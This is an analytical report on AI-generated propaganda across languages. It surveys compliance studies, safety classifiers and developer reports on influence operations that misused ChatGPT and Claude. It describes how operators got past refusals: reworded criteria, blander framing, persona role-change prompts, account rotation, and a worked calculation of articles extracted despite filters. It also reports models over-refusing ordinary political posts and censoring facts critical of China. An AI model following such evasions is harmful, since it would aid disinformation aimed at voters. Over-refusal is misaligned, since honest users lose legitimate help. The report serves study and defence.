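In English and French, Llama was far more careful about named people than about anything else, which looks more like caution about defamation than a check on truth. Much of that caution disappeared in Turkish and Nepali, so a Turkish celebrity is much less protected from prompts in Turkish than from prompts in English. For lies about religious groups, compliance was higher in English than in any of the other seven languages.

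### Human development and the supply of text

Khan and colleagues suspected that models comply more when a country has little presence online. They used the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income on a scale from 0 to 1, as a proxy for that presence. In English, Llama tended to write lies more often about less developed countries. The correlation of −0.35 is very unlikely to be chance (p = 5 × 10⁻⁷), but it accounts for only about 12% of the variation between countries. On the fitted line, a drop of half a point on the index corresponds to about four percentage points more compliance. The gap in compliance between the United States and Eswatini was almost 18 points, so most of it has some other cause.

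The relationship was stronger in French and absent in Nepali, Urdu and Farsi. The Farsi result may be unreliable because it includes a country with a recorded compliance rate of zero, which is probably an error.

Less online text in a language does not always mean weaker safeguards. Igbo has less than any of the other seven languages, yet GPT-4o complied less often in Igbo than in several of them. The researchers suggest that this model tends to refuse when it has little knowledge to draw on. That can't be true of all OpenAI's models, because the smaller GPT-4o Mini refused almost nothing in Yoruba in the Nigerian test described earlier.

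They also compared compliance in each language with that language's share of mC4, a large multilingual collection of web text, and found no significant correlation. This is weak evidence against the rule, because with only eight languages a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be significant.

### Safety classifiers and retrieval

To test safety classifiers, Khan and colleagues ran all 669,280 requests through three generations of Meta's Llama Guard. The first two rarely flagged more than 10% of requests in any language. Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% in English, 50.3% in Urdu, 42.2% in Nepali and 31.9% in Farsi, but only 9.1% in Igbo. ShieldGemma, a larger classifier from Google, flagged 6% in English and none in Igbo, even though its instructions included a rule against misinformation.

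The researchers credit most of Llama Guard 3's improvement to a new category for defamation, but many false stories defame nobody. For example, a request for an article about full-time jobs falling throughout the Biden administration does not clearly fit any of the classifier's categories. The test also included only false claims, so the high figure for Urdu could mean that Llama Guard 3 detects false claims well in Urdu or that it flags too much text, whether true or false.

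Another defence is retrieval-based fact-checking. A model turns the request into a search query, a search service returns five web pages, and the model decides whether they support the claim. If they contradict it, the system does not generate the article. This reduced the number of false articles by up to 53%.

The search step also blocked many articles based on true claims. Khan and colleagues had collected 400 accurate claims from the same fact-checking sources. Llama wrote articles for almost all of them when it did not search first, but far fewer when it did. The model had to label each claim factual or non-factual, with no option for thin or ambiguous evidence, and it tended to choose non-factual when the pages it found did not settle the matter. This harms honest users in places with little online news.

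Searches usually worked best in the language of the place the claim was about, such as Nepali for a claim about Nepal. Accuracy stayed low in Igbo and was highest for claims about the United States. Even these results may overstate how well the method works, because every false claim in the test had already appeared on a fact-checking site, unlike a claim a propagandist has just invented.

### A worked example with two filters

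Suppose an operator sends 1,000 requests for false articles about the United States to a service that uses Llama Guard 3 and then Llama 3.3. If the classifier flags a fraction $f$ of the requests and the model complies with a fraction $c$ of the rest, the number of articles is

$$\text{articles} = 1000 \times (1 - f) \times c$$

The classifier flags 42.6% of requests in English and 42.2% in Nepali, so out of 1,000 requests in each language, 574 reach the model in English and 578 in Nepali. The model complies with 68% of those English requests and 97% of the Nepali ones, which gives the operator about 390 articles in English and 560 in Nepali.

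Almost all of the difference comes from the model's trained refusal. If the classifier had flagged the English requests at its Nepali rate, the English total would have risen by only three.

The calculation assumes that the two filters are independent, that is, that the model is no more likely to refuse requests the classifier catches than requests the classifier misses. This assumption may well be wrong, since both filters seem to react to lies about named people. The result depends heavily on how much they overlap.

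| Which requests the model would refuse | Articles from English requests | Articles from Nepali requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and unflagged ones equally often | 390 | 560 |
| Only ones that the classifier also flags | 574 | 578 |
| Only ones that the classifier misses | 254 | 548 |

With complete overlap, trained refusal stops only what the classifier has already stopped, so the language gap almost vanishes. Replacing the human-annotated compliance rates with the machine-judged rates from the larger run also changes the totals, to about 375 articles in English and between 420 and 505 in Nepali.

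In Igbo, the classifier is the weak point. It would let about 909 of 1,000 requests reach the model. At machine-judged compliance rates of 65% to 81%, the model would then write roughly 590 to 735 articles. If the classifier flagged as many requests in Igbo as in English, the total would be about 370 to 465. These totals count every compliant answer as an article, even if its Igbo is poor.

An operator can also make up for refusals by asking again. If the outcome of each request is independent of the others, getting 560 articles would take about 1,435 requests in English, compared with 1,000 in Nepali. The extra requests would add little expense or time, but they would leave about 875 blocked requests in the developer's records, compared with 440 in Nepali, giving the developer more chances to notice the account.

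### English prompts with other output languages

The GlobalLies requests changed prompt language and output language together. Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation* by writing their requests in English and adding an instruction to produce the text in English, Russian, Portuguese or Hindi. Their dataset, AI-TRAITS, contains about 1.6 million texts based on 324 false narratives. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and five smaller open-weight models generated the texts.

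Most of the requests also described the intended reader by country, generation and political leaning (for example, a right-wing American baby boomer), with 150 combinations in all. The researchers compared these personalised requests with plain ones. In the table, compliance is the percentage of well-formed answers that delivered the false story without a warning, averaged over the eight models. The last column gives a score out of 100 for how fully GPT-4o's texts reflected the described reader.

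| Output language | Compliance, plain request | Compliance, personalised request | GPT-4o tailoring score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.6 | 83.5 | 96 |
| Russian | 76.5 | 80.4 | 81 |
| Portuguese | 80.7 | 84.0 | 91 |
| Hindi | 80.3 | 80.4 | 66 |

With plain requests, results for the four output languages differed by about five points at most. In GlobalLies, Llama's compliance for Nigeria varied by 31 points depending on the prompt language. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and claims, but it suggests that refusal depends more on the prompt language than on the output language.

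Describing the intended reader in the prompt raised compliance from 78.2% to 82.2% overall. The increase was largest in English, at 7.8 points, and negligible in Hindi. Gemma's compliance rose from 53.5% to 63.6%, while Llama's fell slightly. Leite and colleagues treat personalisation as a way around safeguards but did not establish why it works. Tailoring a text to an audience is a normal request in marketing, which may make the task look more legitimate.

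They also report that most models refused most often in Russian and least often in Portuguese and Hindi, and conclude that safeguards are weaker in Portuguese and Hindi. The evidence for this is mixed. The dataset has twice as many personalised texts in Russian as in Hindi, which would inflate a simple count of Russian refusals. Once the requests were personalised, compliance in Russian and Hindi differed by no more than a tenth of a point.

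Language had a clearer effect on quality. Tailoring was generally best in English and worst in Hindi, where no model scored above 76. Claude was an exception, scoring slightly higher in Hindi than in English. Some smaller models had more basic problems. One of them, Vicuna, broke off early or switched to the wrong language in about 30% of its answers. The Hindi tailoring scores are not very reliable, however, because the human annotators whose labels served as the standard agreed barely more often than chance.

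Personalised texts contained more persuasion techniques, such as appeals to group loyalty. The average rose from 3.0 to 4.3 per text and was highest in texts for readers in India (5.5) and Brazil (5.0). The researchers compared every country with a single baseline for all four languages, so part of the Indian and Brazilian figures may come from the language rather than the personalisation. They also did not test the texts on readers, and a text with more techniques is not necessarily more convincing.

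### Tests on newer models

The models in AI-TRAITS were the newest available in December 2024. Kaneko and colleagues tested later models on news from 34 countries and territories in 22 languages. They report that defences were strongest for the United States and stronger in English-speaking places than elsewhere. This result is based on how harmful the finished articles were, on a scale from 0 to 4, not on how often models refused.

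Kaneko and colleagues then translated the non-English articles and instructions into English to see whether the models would handle them more safely. The harm scores changed by no more than 0.16, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The subject of the news therefore seems to have mattered more than the language of the request, which agrees with the country effect in GlobalLies. But the study left out politically unstable countries and those with laws against fake news. Its languages include Latvian and Indonesian but not Hindi, Urdu or any African language, so the test cannot establish what happens where safeguards are likely to be weakest.

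The commercial models complied less often than the open-weight ones, but the articles they wrote were more harmful. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 averaged between 2.7 and 3.1 on the harm scale, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 for the six open-weight models. The commercial models' compliance rose to about three-quarters when the researchers used known tricks for getting around refusal.

*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026) collected 17,280 social media texts from 16 open-weight models in English and nine other European languages, including Polish, Hungarian, Estonian and Ukrainian. Half of the requests asked for support for a false narrative and half for arguments against it. Refusal messages appeared in 19% of the English texts and in 5% to 13% of the texts in each other language. Garbled or irrelevant material appeared in 2% of the English texts,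 19% of the German texts and about 30% or more of the texts in each remaining language. An operator working outside English would have received fewer refusals but discarded more of the output.

That trade-off had largely disappeared in the better models. On average across all ten languages, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 produced refusal messages in 32% of its texts and wrote in the wrong language more than a quarter of the time. Its successor, Llama 3.3, produced refusal messages in 1% and nearly always used the right language. Qwen3-32B hardly ever refused, and only 2% of its texts contained garbled material. In GlobalLies, however, Llama 3.3 refused about a third of the English requests about the United States, so its behaviour depends heavily on the kind of request.

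Not every test finds a language gap. In *Anecdoctoring* (2025), which built its requests from fact-checked claims in English, Spanish and Hindi, GPT models complied about equally often in all three languages. A small Llama model complied least often overall, but when the researchers asked for news articles instead of tweets, it complied much more often in Hindi than in the other two.

The most recent test covers only English. Each week, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) takes claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, leaves out those that an automated fact-check finds true, and asks models to write social media posts promoting the rest. In July 2026 it tested 17 models, and also asked them for posts about uncontroversial facts, such as Finland joining NATO, and about well-documented facts that are critical of China. The table shows,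 for seven of the models, the percentage of requests that produced a post that kept the claim or made it worse.

| Model | State propaganda claims | Uncontroversial facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45 | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64 | 98 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 96 | 18 |
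| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 | 98 |

The Claude models wrote propaganda at low rates partly because they were reluctant to write political posts in general, which would also hinder an honest campaigner. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote few posts about facts critical of China, so some of their refusals look like political censorship rather than protection against disinformation. The models also differed in how they changed claims. GPT-5.6 Sol never made a claim more harmful and toned it down in 35% of its answers, while Ministral 14B invented further damaging details in 62%.

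Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in languages other than English. A model that already complies 91% of the time in English can't comply much more often. A language gap would matter most for the models that are most cautious in English, and the multilingual tests of false news described here include no models from after 2025.

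## How propagandists use AI in non-English markets

Researchers' tests measure what a model writes when asked for propaganda, but most of the public evidence about what propagandists ask for comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which ban accounts they catch running influence operations and publish reports on some of them. Their staff can see what social media platforms can't, such as the language an operator typed in and work that was never posted. But each company sees only how people use its own models and chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse.

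Most of these operators used AI models only for specific tasks, within operations that also had websites, fake accounts and paid staff.

### Translation and localisation

In late 2025 a group of ChatGPT users set out to defend Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), they very likely worked from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and some probably from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan, who had links to a for-hire operator, wrote prompts in English and the others mostly wrote in Russian, but they wanted output in Argentinian Spanish. ChatGPT translated Russian articles about the case and also wrote short general news items about Argentina, which the operators posted on Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets. OpenAI named the operation "Trolling Stone" because some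 of its comments attacked the Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had reported on Rudnev.

Weak refusal training in Spanish would have made little difference to these operators, as in the invented example of the Russian speaker and the Mexican voters.

State media use AI models to produce articles for non-English markets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a contractor with links to Russia who used Claude to turn material from Telegram channels into articles in Latin American Spanish. The articles went to Sputnik en Español, a Russian state outlet, and to a Telegram channel presented as independent.

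Localisation can also mean changing the politics of a story. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news websites to a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some were original, and others were real news stories that Claude had rewritten with a slant for a particular national audience. The agency sometimes had the same story rewritten with opposite political slants for different readers. On 11 September 2025, its sites published, within three minutes of each other, almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, with the tone adjusted for each region.

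Anthropic suspects that one or more of the agency's customers had a stake in that conflict, but could not identify them. Only 318 of the articles, less than 4%, were about the Democratic Republic of Congo.

### Articles under false names

Dr Manuel Godsin supposedly holds a doctorate from the University of Bergen and writes about African politics. OpenAI found Godsin's name on 53 online articles but no credible evidence that he exists. A photograph published as his also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

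The ChatGPT user behind many of these articles was probably in Russia. They usually wrote prompts in English, but sometimes pasted instructions and edits in Russian, which they attributed to a manager. The articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States, often through local subjects such as court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya. One argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said would antagonise Donald Trump's team. OpenAI therefore called the operation "No Bell".

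News websites in several African countries published the articles. The same user wrote posts for Facebook pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. One page, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5", so the operators probably acquired it from someone else. OpenAI does not say what language the output was in, but its examples from South Africa and Ghana are in English, which lets a propagandist reach many African readers without using an African language.

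An Iranian operation that OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines" used seven false names. Its operators wrote their prompts mainly in Persian and used ChatGPT to improve long articles and draft pitches to editors, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, which were in English and dealt with the US-Iran conflict.

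One person in Bangladesh automated most of the work of producing fake news. Anthropic found that the operator had written a program called "fake_news_3.py", which requested Bengali material from Claude in batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The operator ran at least 100 batches, which produced 300 false stories. Other software turned the text into audio and video for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

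The stories promoted the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and were meant for the party's rural supporters with limited literacy. The operator asked for stories simple enough for "village people" and boasted that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for any of this.

The Bengali case is closest to the requests in GlobalLies, because the operator asked for invented news in the audience's language. But Anthropic does not report how often Claude refused or which language the instructions were in, so the case can't show whether working in Bengali made Claude easier to misuse. The operator had to rotate through 29 accounts to get around usage limits and detection, so account monitoring caused some inconvenience.

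### Comments in batches

Most of the fake Trolling Stone comments appeared under articles that the operation had produced for its invented newspapers. Written instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. The operators also left comments about Rudnev under *Rolling Stone* Argentina's posts about music. On Instagram, someone replied "eh????" to one of these comments beneath a picture of the magazine's cover star.

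"Fish Food" is OpenAI's name for a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media brand whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The accounts' users usually wrote prompts in Russian and asked for text in Russian, English, Spanish and other languages. Some of the output appeared under Rybar's name. The main user also generated batches of English comments, which appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. In one set of four Telegram posts, the second quoted the first and the fourth quoted the third, although the same ChatGPT account had generated all four.

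Anthropic found a Kenyan operator who asked for political tweets in groups of exactly 50 and used the same template to promote retail brands.

### Forged documents and recordings

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers Bogus Bylines and a Russian operation in Latin America called "Dark Clark". The Russian operators mainly wrote prompts in Russian, and Antoniuk reports that they used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

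Johnson (2026) describes two of the recordings in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. One purported to be Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. The other appeared during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

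Dark Clark's most elaborate deception needed little technology. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima from a fake education authority address. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament.

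In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to help forge communications from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, working from original design files. The operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants to provoke action by the security forces. When Claude refused, the operator switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources.

### Running personas

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. The operator used Claude to write the personas' replies in the appropriate language and to decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post.

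For that second task, the model only has to read the audience's language, not write it. Safeguards also have very little text to check, because the output may be a single word such as "like". Anthropic does not name the languages of the prompts or outputs.

The operator may have been an actor whose accounts OpenAI banned in 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links that actor to an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier in 2025, most likely this one.

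In 2026 Anthropic banned another account whose user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts, and linked the banned account with high confidence to United Arab Emirates officials. A standing instruction file set Claude's mission for every session, which was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide.

Besides using fake influencers, the user copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation for a front group that published human rights reports, and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament. Claude drafted testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. In its summary of trends, Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered, but in its account of the case, it says it could not confirm that any of the testimony reached its audience. Anthropic does not state the languages of the prompts or the posts.

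In an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, the operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and copy the activist's style. They told Claude in Persian that it was now the activist, and used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize they were talking to an impersonator. The operators also collected nearly 52,000 messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Because such messages are private, moderators and researchers can't find them by monitoring public posts.

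### Internal reports and office work

Dark Clark's Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unidentified superior. Bot Mutiny notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content. The reports discussed wages, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation on India and Latin America, so OpenAI concluded that the operators were running it. Its researchers in Latin America seem not to have known who employed them.

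Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, notes that the operators also exaggerated, taking credit for things that had happened without them. They also claimed credit for a fabricated story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs, which investigators had already linked to a Russian influence network called Politology. OpenAI could not determine whether the operators belonged to that network or were taking credit for its work.

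Anthropic also linked the operator in the Central African Republic to Politology. This operator used Claude to score journalists' articles, recommend whom to dismiss, and write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. When Claude objected to the political criteria for scoring articles, the operator gave them neutral names and continued.

Other operators used models to communicate with colleagues or clients. A Russian-speaking member of Trolling Stone had ChatGPT translate instructions into English for a contact in Pakistan. Fish Food's main user asked for an English list of services that Rybar could sell and for proposals for campaigns in Africa costing up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT polish status reports on operations that employed hundreds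 of people and ran open-weight models locally.

None of this office work has to be in the audience's language, so weaker safeguards in that language don't affect it.

### Which languages the operators used

The table covers the operations described above, except those mentioned only briefly. It also includes a case where people working in or for three Iranian state propaganda bodies used Claude to write campaign plans, manuals and posts. OpenAI reported the first five operations and Anthropic the rest.

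| Operation | Operator's origin | Prompt language | Output language | Target | What AI did | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and probably others | Mostly Russian, some English | Argentinian Spanish | Argentina | Articles, translations, comments | Low 4 |
| No Bell | Probably Russia | Mostly English, some Russian | Not stated; examples in English | Sub-Saharan Africa | Articles, Facebook posts | Low 4 |
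| Fish Food | At least partly Russia | Mostly Russian | Russian, English, Spanish and others | Several regions | Posts, comments, sales proposals | High 3 |
| Dark Clark | Russia | Mostly Russian | Presumably Spanish for the forgeries | Latin America | Mostly internal reports; some forgeries | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines | Iran | Mostly Persian | English; comments also in Persian | Readers of international news | Article editing, pitches, comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
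| Influence for hire, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Several, not named | Several countries | Replies, decisions to like or share | Not stated |
| Network linked to UAE officials | United Arab Emirates | Not stated | Not stated | Muslim Brotherhood, Sudan debate, UN | Reports, testimony, personal files | 3 |
| Central African radio | Russian speaker in Bangui | Not stated | Not stated | Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, forgeries, staff scoring | 4 |
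| French advertising agency | France | Not stated | About 20 languages | Six continents | Writing and rewriting articles | 2 |
| Bengali fake news | Bangladesh | Not stated | Bengali | Rural Bangladesh | Headlines, stories, image prompts | 3 |
| Iranian state bodies | Iran | Not stated | Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish, English | Iran and abroad | Campaign plans, manuals, posts | 3 |
| Iranian exile group | Not stated | At least partly Persian | Mostly Persian | Iranians at home and abroad | Live chats, posts, profiles | 2 |

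The prompt language is known for six of the twelve operations, and none of the six prompted in a low-resource language. Four prompted mainly in Russian or Persian, although all four targeted audiences who read other languages. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also describes operators who wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for text in English, Italian and Japanese as well as Chinese. Operators seem to write prompts in a language that is convenient for them. The developers do not mention any operator choosing a language because a model refused less in it.

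The output languages are mostly large ones too. English, Spanish and Russian have enormous amounts of text online, and Arabic and Persian have plenty, though Persian lacks labelled data. Bengali, Urdu and Malay have less. Researchers sometimes class Bengali as low-resource, although it has more than 200 million speakers and much more text online than Hausa or Tajik.

A clearer case may be among the languages that Anthropic does not name. Sango, an official language of the Central African Republic alongside French, has very little digital text. If Claude wrote radio scripts in Sango, that would be a documented case of AI propaganda in a language that is low-resource by any definition. The French agency's 20 or so languages could also include some small ones.

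The small number of such cases is weak evidence that propagandists avoid small languages. OpenAI and Anthropic may detect misuse less often in languages that few of their staff can read, and they can't see what operators do with open-weight models.

### What decided how far the content spread

In 2024 Ben Nimmo of OpenAI, who had devised the Breakout Scale, argued that AI helps operators with volume and translation but not with distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). The later Fish Food case was close to an experiment on this point. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts, with views ranging from 57 to more than 150,000.

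The first account had over 600,000 followers and the second had 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. This is reasonable, but follower counts don't fully explain the gap in views. The larger account had roughly 700 times as many followers, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views, and the wording of the tweets also differed.

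Small accounts sometimes get many views. OpenAI (2025) describes a TikTok channel with an AI newsreader and about 1,900 followers, run by an operation called "Stop News". Its videos had between 87 and 63,300 views. Something other than the account must have made the difference, perhaps the subject or TikTok's recommendations. None of the videos seems to have spread further.

The other main influence on reach is whether an operation gets its material into real news outlets. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI had exposed 30 operations in two and a half years and found that those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Bogus Bylines allows a comparison within a single operation, whose articles OpenAI put in Category Four and whose social media comments it put in Category Two.

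The ratings exaggerate this pattern, because an operation that reaches mainstream media is rated Category Four on the Breakout Scale, however few people read the article. Trolling Stone ranks above Fish Food because some regional Argentinian outlets published its articles, even though its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions and Fish Food's tweet was seen 150,000 times. OpenAI does not report how many people read the Trolling Stone articles.

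Outlets also differ in how carefully they choose what to publish. One of the Bogus Bylines personas posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication. Another outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but Johnson reports that the operation's stories often drew few comments or reactions.

Dark Clark is better evidence because people outside the operation responded to it. Fact-checkers investigated its claims, governments denied them and a European politician commented. It was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted. As far as OpenAI could see, AI wrote little of its public material. The Social Research Center published more than 60 articles, many of them original work by its human researchers. The French agency, by contrast, used Claude to produce thousands of articles for obscure websites.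 Most of those that Anthropic identified attracted little visible attention, though Anthropic shut down the operation before it had built an audience.

In Anthropic's cases, propaganda reached the most real people through state media that already had an audience. The operator in the Central African Republic supplied material to Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station that broadcast it daily. The research project All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had created and funded the station in 2017, years before Claude existed.

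Apparent placements can also turn out to be false. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional.

The quality of AI text still matters, because an editor has to accept an article before an outlet can spread it. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, argued that AI helped the Iranian operators write English that felt authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. An operator trying to place articles in Hausa or Tajik newspapers would need a model that writes those languages equally well.

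## AI in election interference in non-English markets

An election has a fixed date, so researchers can ask whether propaganda reached voters before they voted. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations, several of which were timed to national elections. Anthropic could see what the operators made with Claude, but it had much less evidence of what voters saw.

### How the Malaysian platform worked

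One of the nine was a commercial platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. The operator used Claude to build it and sold access to it. The operator presented the platform as a tool for countering disinformation, but described it in sales material as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

The operator loaded census figures, election results and millions of voter records into the system, which profiled voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. The profiles focused on race, religion and royalty, the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics.

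The platform also managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Each account went through a warm-up period meant to make it look like an ordinary user's. The software regularly changed the accounts' cookies and IP addresses, which social media companies can use to spot accounts under common control. The platform's users could choose on a dashboard how many artificial views a target should receive. Anthropic saw one request for a million views for the account of the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, which would take an average of 1,000 views from each fake account.

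A fake news site called Malaysia Pulse copied articles from real Malaysian outlets. Claude rewrote them several times, and the site published them under invented reporters' names. It also carried articles from Russian and Chinese outlets such as Sputnik and Xinhua, after removing any mention of the outlets' links to the state.

The operators also produced fake intelligence dossiers containing allegations against an opposition politician and civil society organisations. Claude found nothing in its own research to support the allegations against the people named.

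Claude refused some requests. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that suggested a psychological operation. The operator negotiated blander wording and carried on. Kaneko and colleagues had found a similar weakness in their experiment, where models refused far more often if the prompt called the task fake news.

### Who ran it and in which languages

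The identity of the platform's operator is in dispute. Anthropic reports clear links between the platform and BBS Bilişim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. 12punto's *Anthropic'ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026) includes a denial from BBS Teknoloji. According to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic'ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması*, the company blamed a similarity of names.

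Nobody has publicly identified a customer either. Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026) described the operation as supporting the prime minister, and the million-view request and the attack on an opposition politician both suggest this. But anyone with access could have typed Anwar's name into the dashboard, including a salesperson preparing a demonstration. 12punto reports that Anthropic found no evidence that Anwar, his party or the government ordered the work, but Anthropic's case study does not include that statement. It does mention that the operator sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

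The case is hard to classify as foreign or domestic interference because the seller seems to have been foreign, but a Malaysian client could have used the platform against other Malaysians.

Anthropic does not say which languages the prompts or output were in. Malaysian media publish in Malay, English, Chinese and Tamil, and the fake news site's English name does not show which the operator used. Claude could do much of the platform's work, including writing the software, processing the voter records and helping inflate view counts, without producing any Malay, so a safeguard gap in Malay would matter only for the articles, dossiers and posts.

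### Whether it reached voters

Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale because it appeared on several platforms but showed no sign of spreading into real communities. A linked YouTube channel had posted a single video. The operator's dashboards recorded millions of views for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures. Even if they are accurate, they count views that the platform faked, so they are weak evidence of how many people saw the content.

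The constituency profiles are also weak evidence of reach. They show that the operator could have tailored messages to different places, but Anthropic gives no examples of messages that reached their intended voters.

The Straits Times' *'Many comments don't mean many people'* (2026) likewise found no evidence of an effect on elections. Anthropic exposed the platform on 10 September 2026, before Malaysia's next general election. The Malaysia Pulse domain was registered four months earlier, but Anthropic gives no dates for the start of the operation or for the ban.

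Exposing the operation had more visible political effects than the operation itself. Koh (2026), in *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds*, treated the operation as part of continuing efforts to manipulate Malaysia's online debate. The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) reported that the youth wing of the Malaysian Chinese Association and the Barisan Nasional coalition called for a joint investigation and stronger laws. Sheik Mazrul (2026), in *Amirudin dodges call for Anwar to address fake social media support allegations*, reported that in October a vice-president of Prime Minister Anwar's party sidestepped a call for Anwar to address allegations of fake support on social media.

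The investigation then stalled. Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026) reports that in mid-November the communications ministry told parliament that the regulator was seeking more information from Anthropic. On 23 November the deputy communications minister said there had been no progress because Anthropic had not replied. Morden's *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (2026) reports an opposition politician's complaint that the deputy minister had given the same answer on 11 November. The operator had tried to sell a contract to the same regulator, which depended on a company in another country for the evidence.

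### Moldova's 2025 election

Moldova held a parliamentary election on 28 September 2025. Its official language is Romanian, but many Moldovans also speak Russian.

Anthropic found that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of a Russian state news organisation, used Claude to turn Romanian-language and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition social media posts into articles in Russian. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Before the election, the same person spread fabricated and defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu.

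Other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated the stories. A reader who saw a claim on Telegram and searched for confirmation might find it on RIA Novosti and several other sites, and mistake these for separate reports, though they all came from one editor. The method is older than AI, but with Claude one person could translate, rewrite and slant more material than they could have alone.

Claude had to read Romanian for this work, but it wrote in Russian, one of the languages with the most text online. Weak refusal training in Romanian would therefore probably have helped the editor little, and better moderation of Romanian posts would not have caught the articles.

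There is little evidence that the content reached many people. Anthropic matched one Claude-written text exactly to a Telegram post, which had about 2,090 views. Even if every view had come from a different Moldovan, the post would have reached less than 0.1% of Moldova's roughly 2.4 million people. RIA Novosti published similar headlines, and other pro-Kremlin sites copied its article, but Anthropic gives no readership figures for any of these outlets and could not tell how much of their output had passed through Claude.

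The Breakout Scale is also awkward to apply here because state media have an audience from the start. Anthropic did not rate this case.

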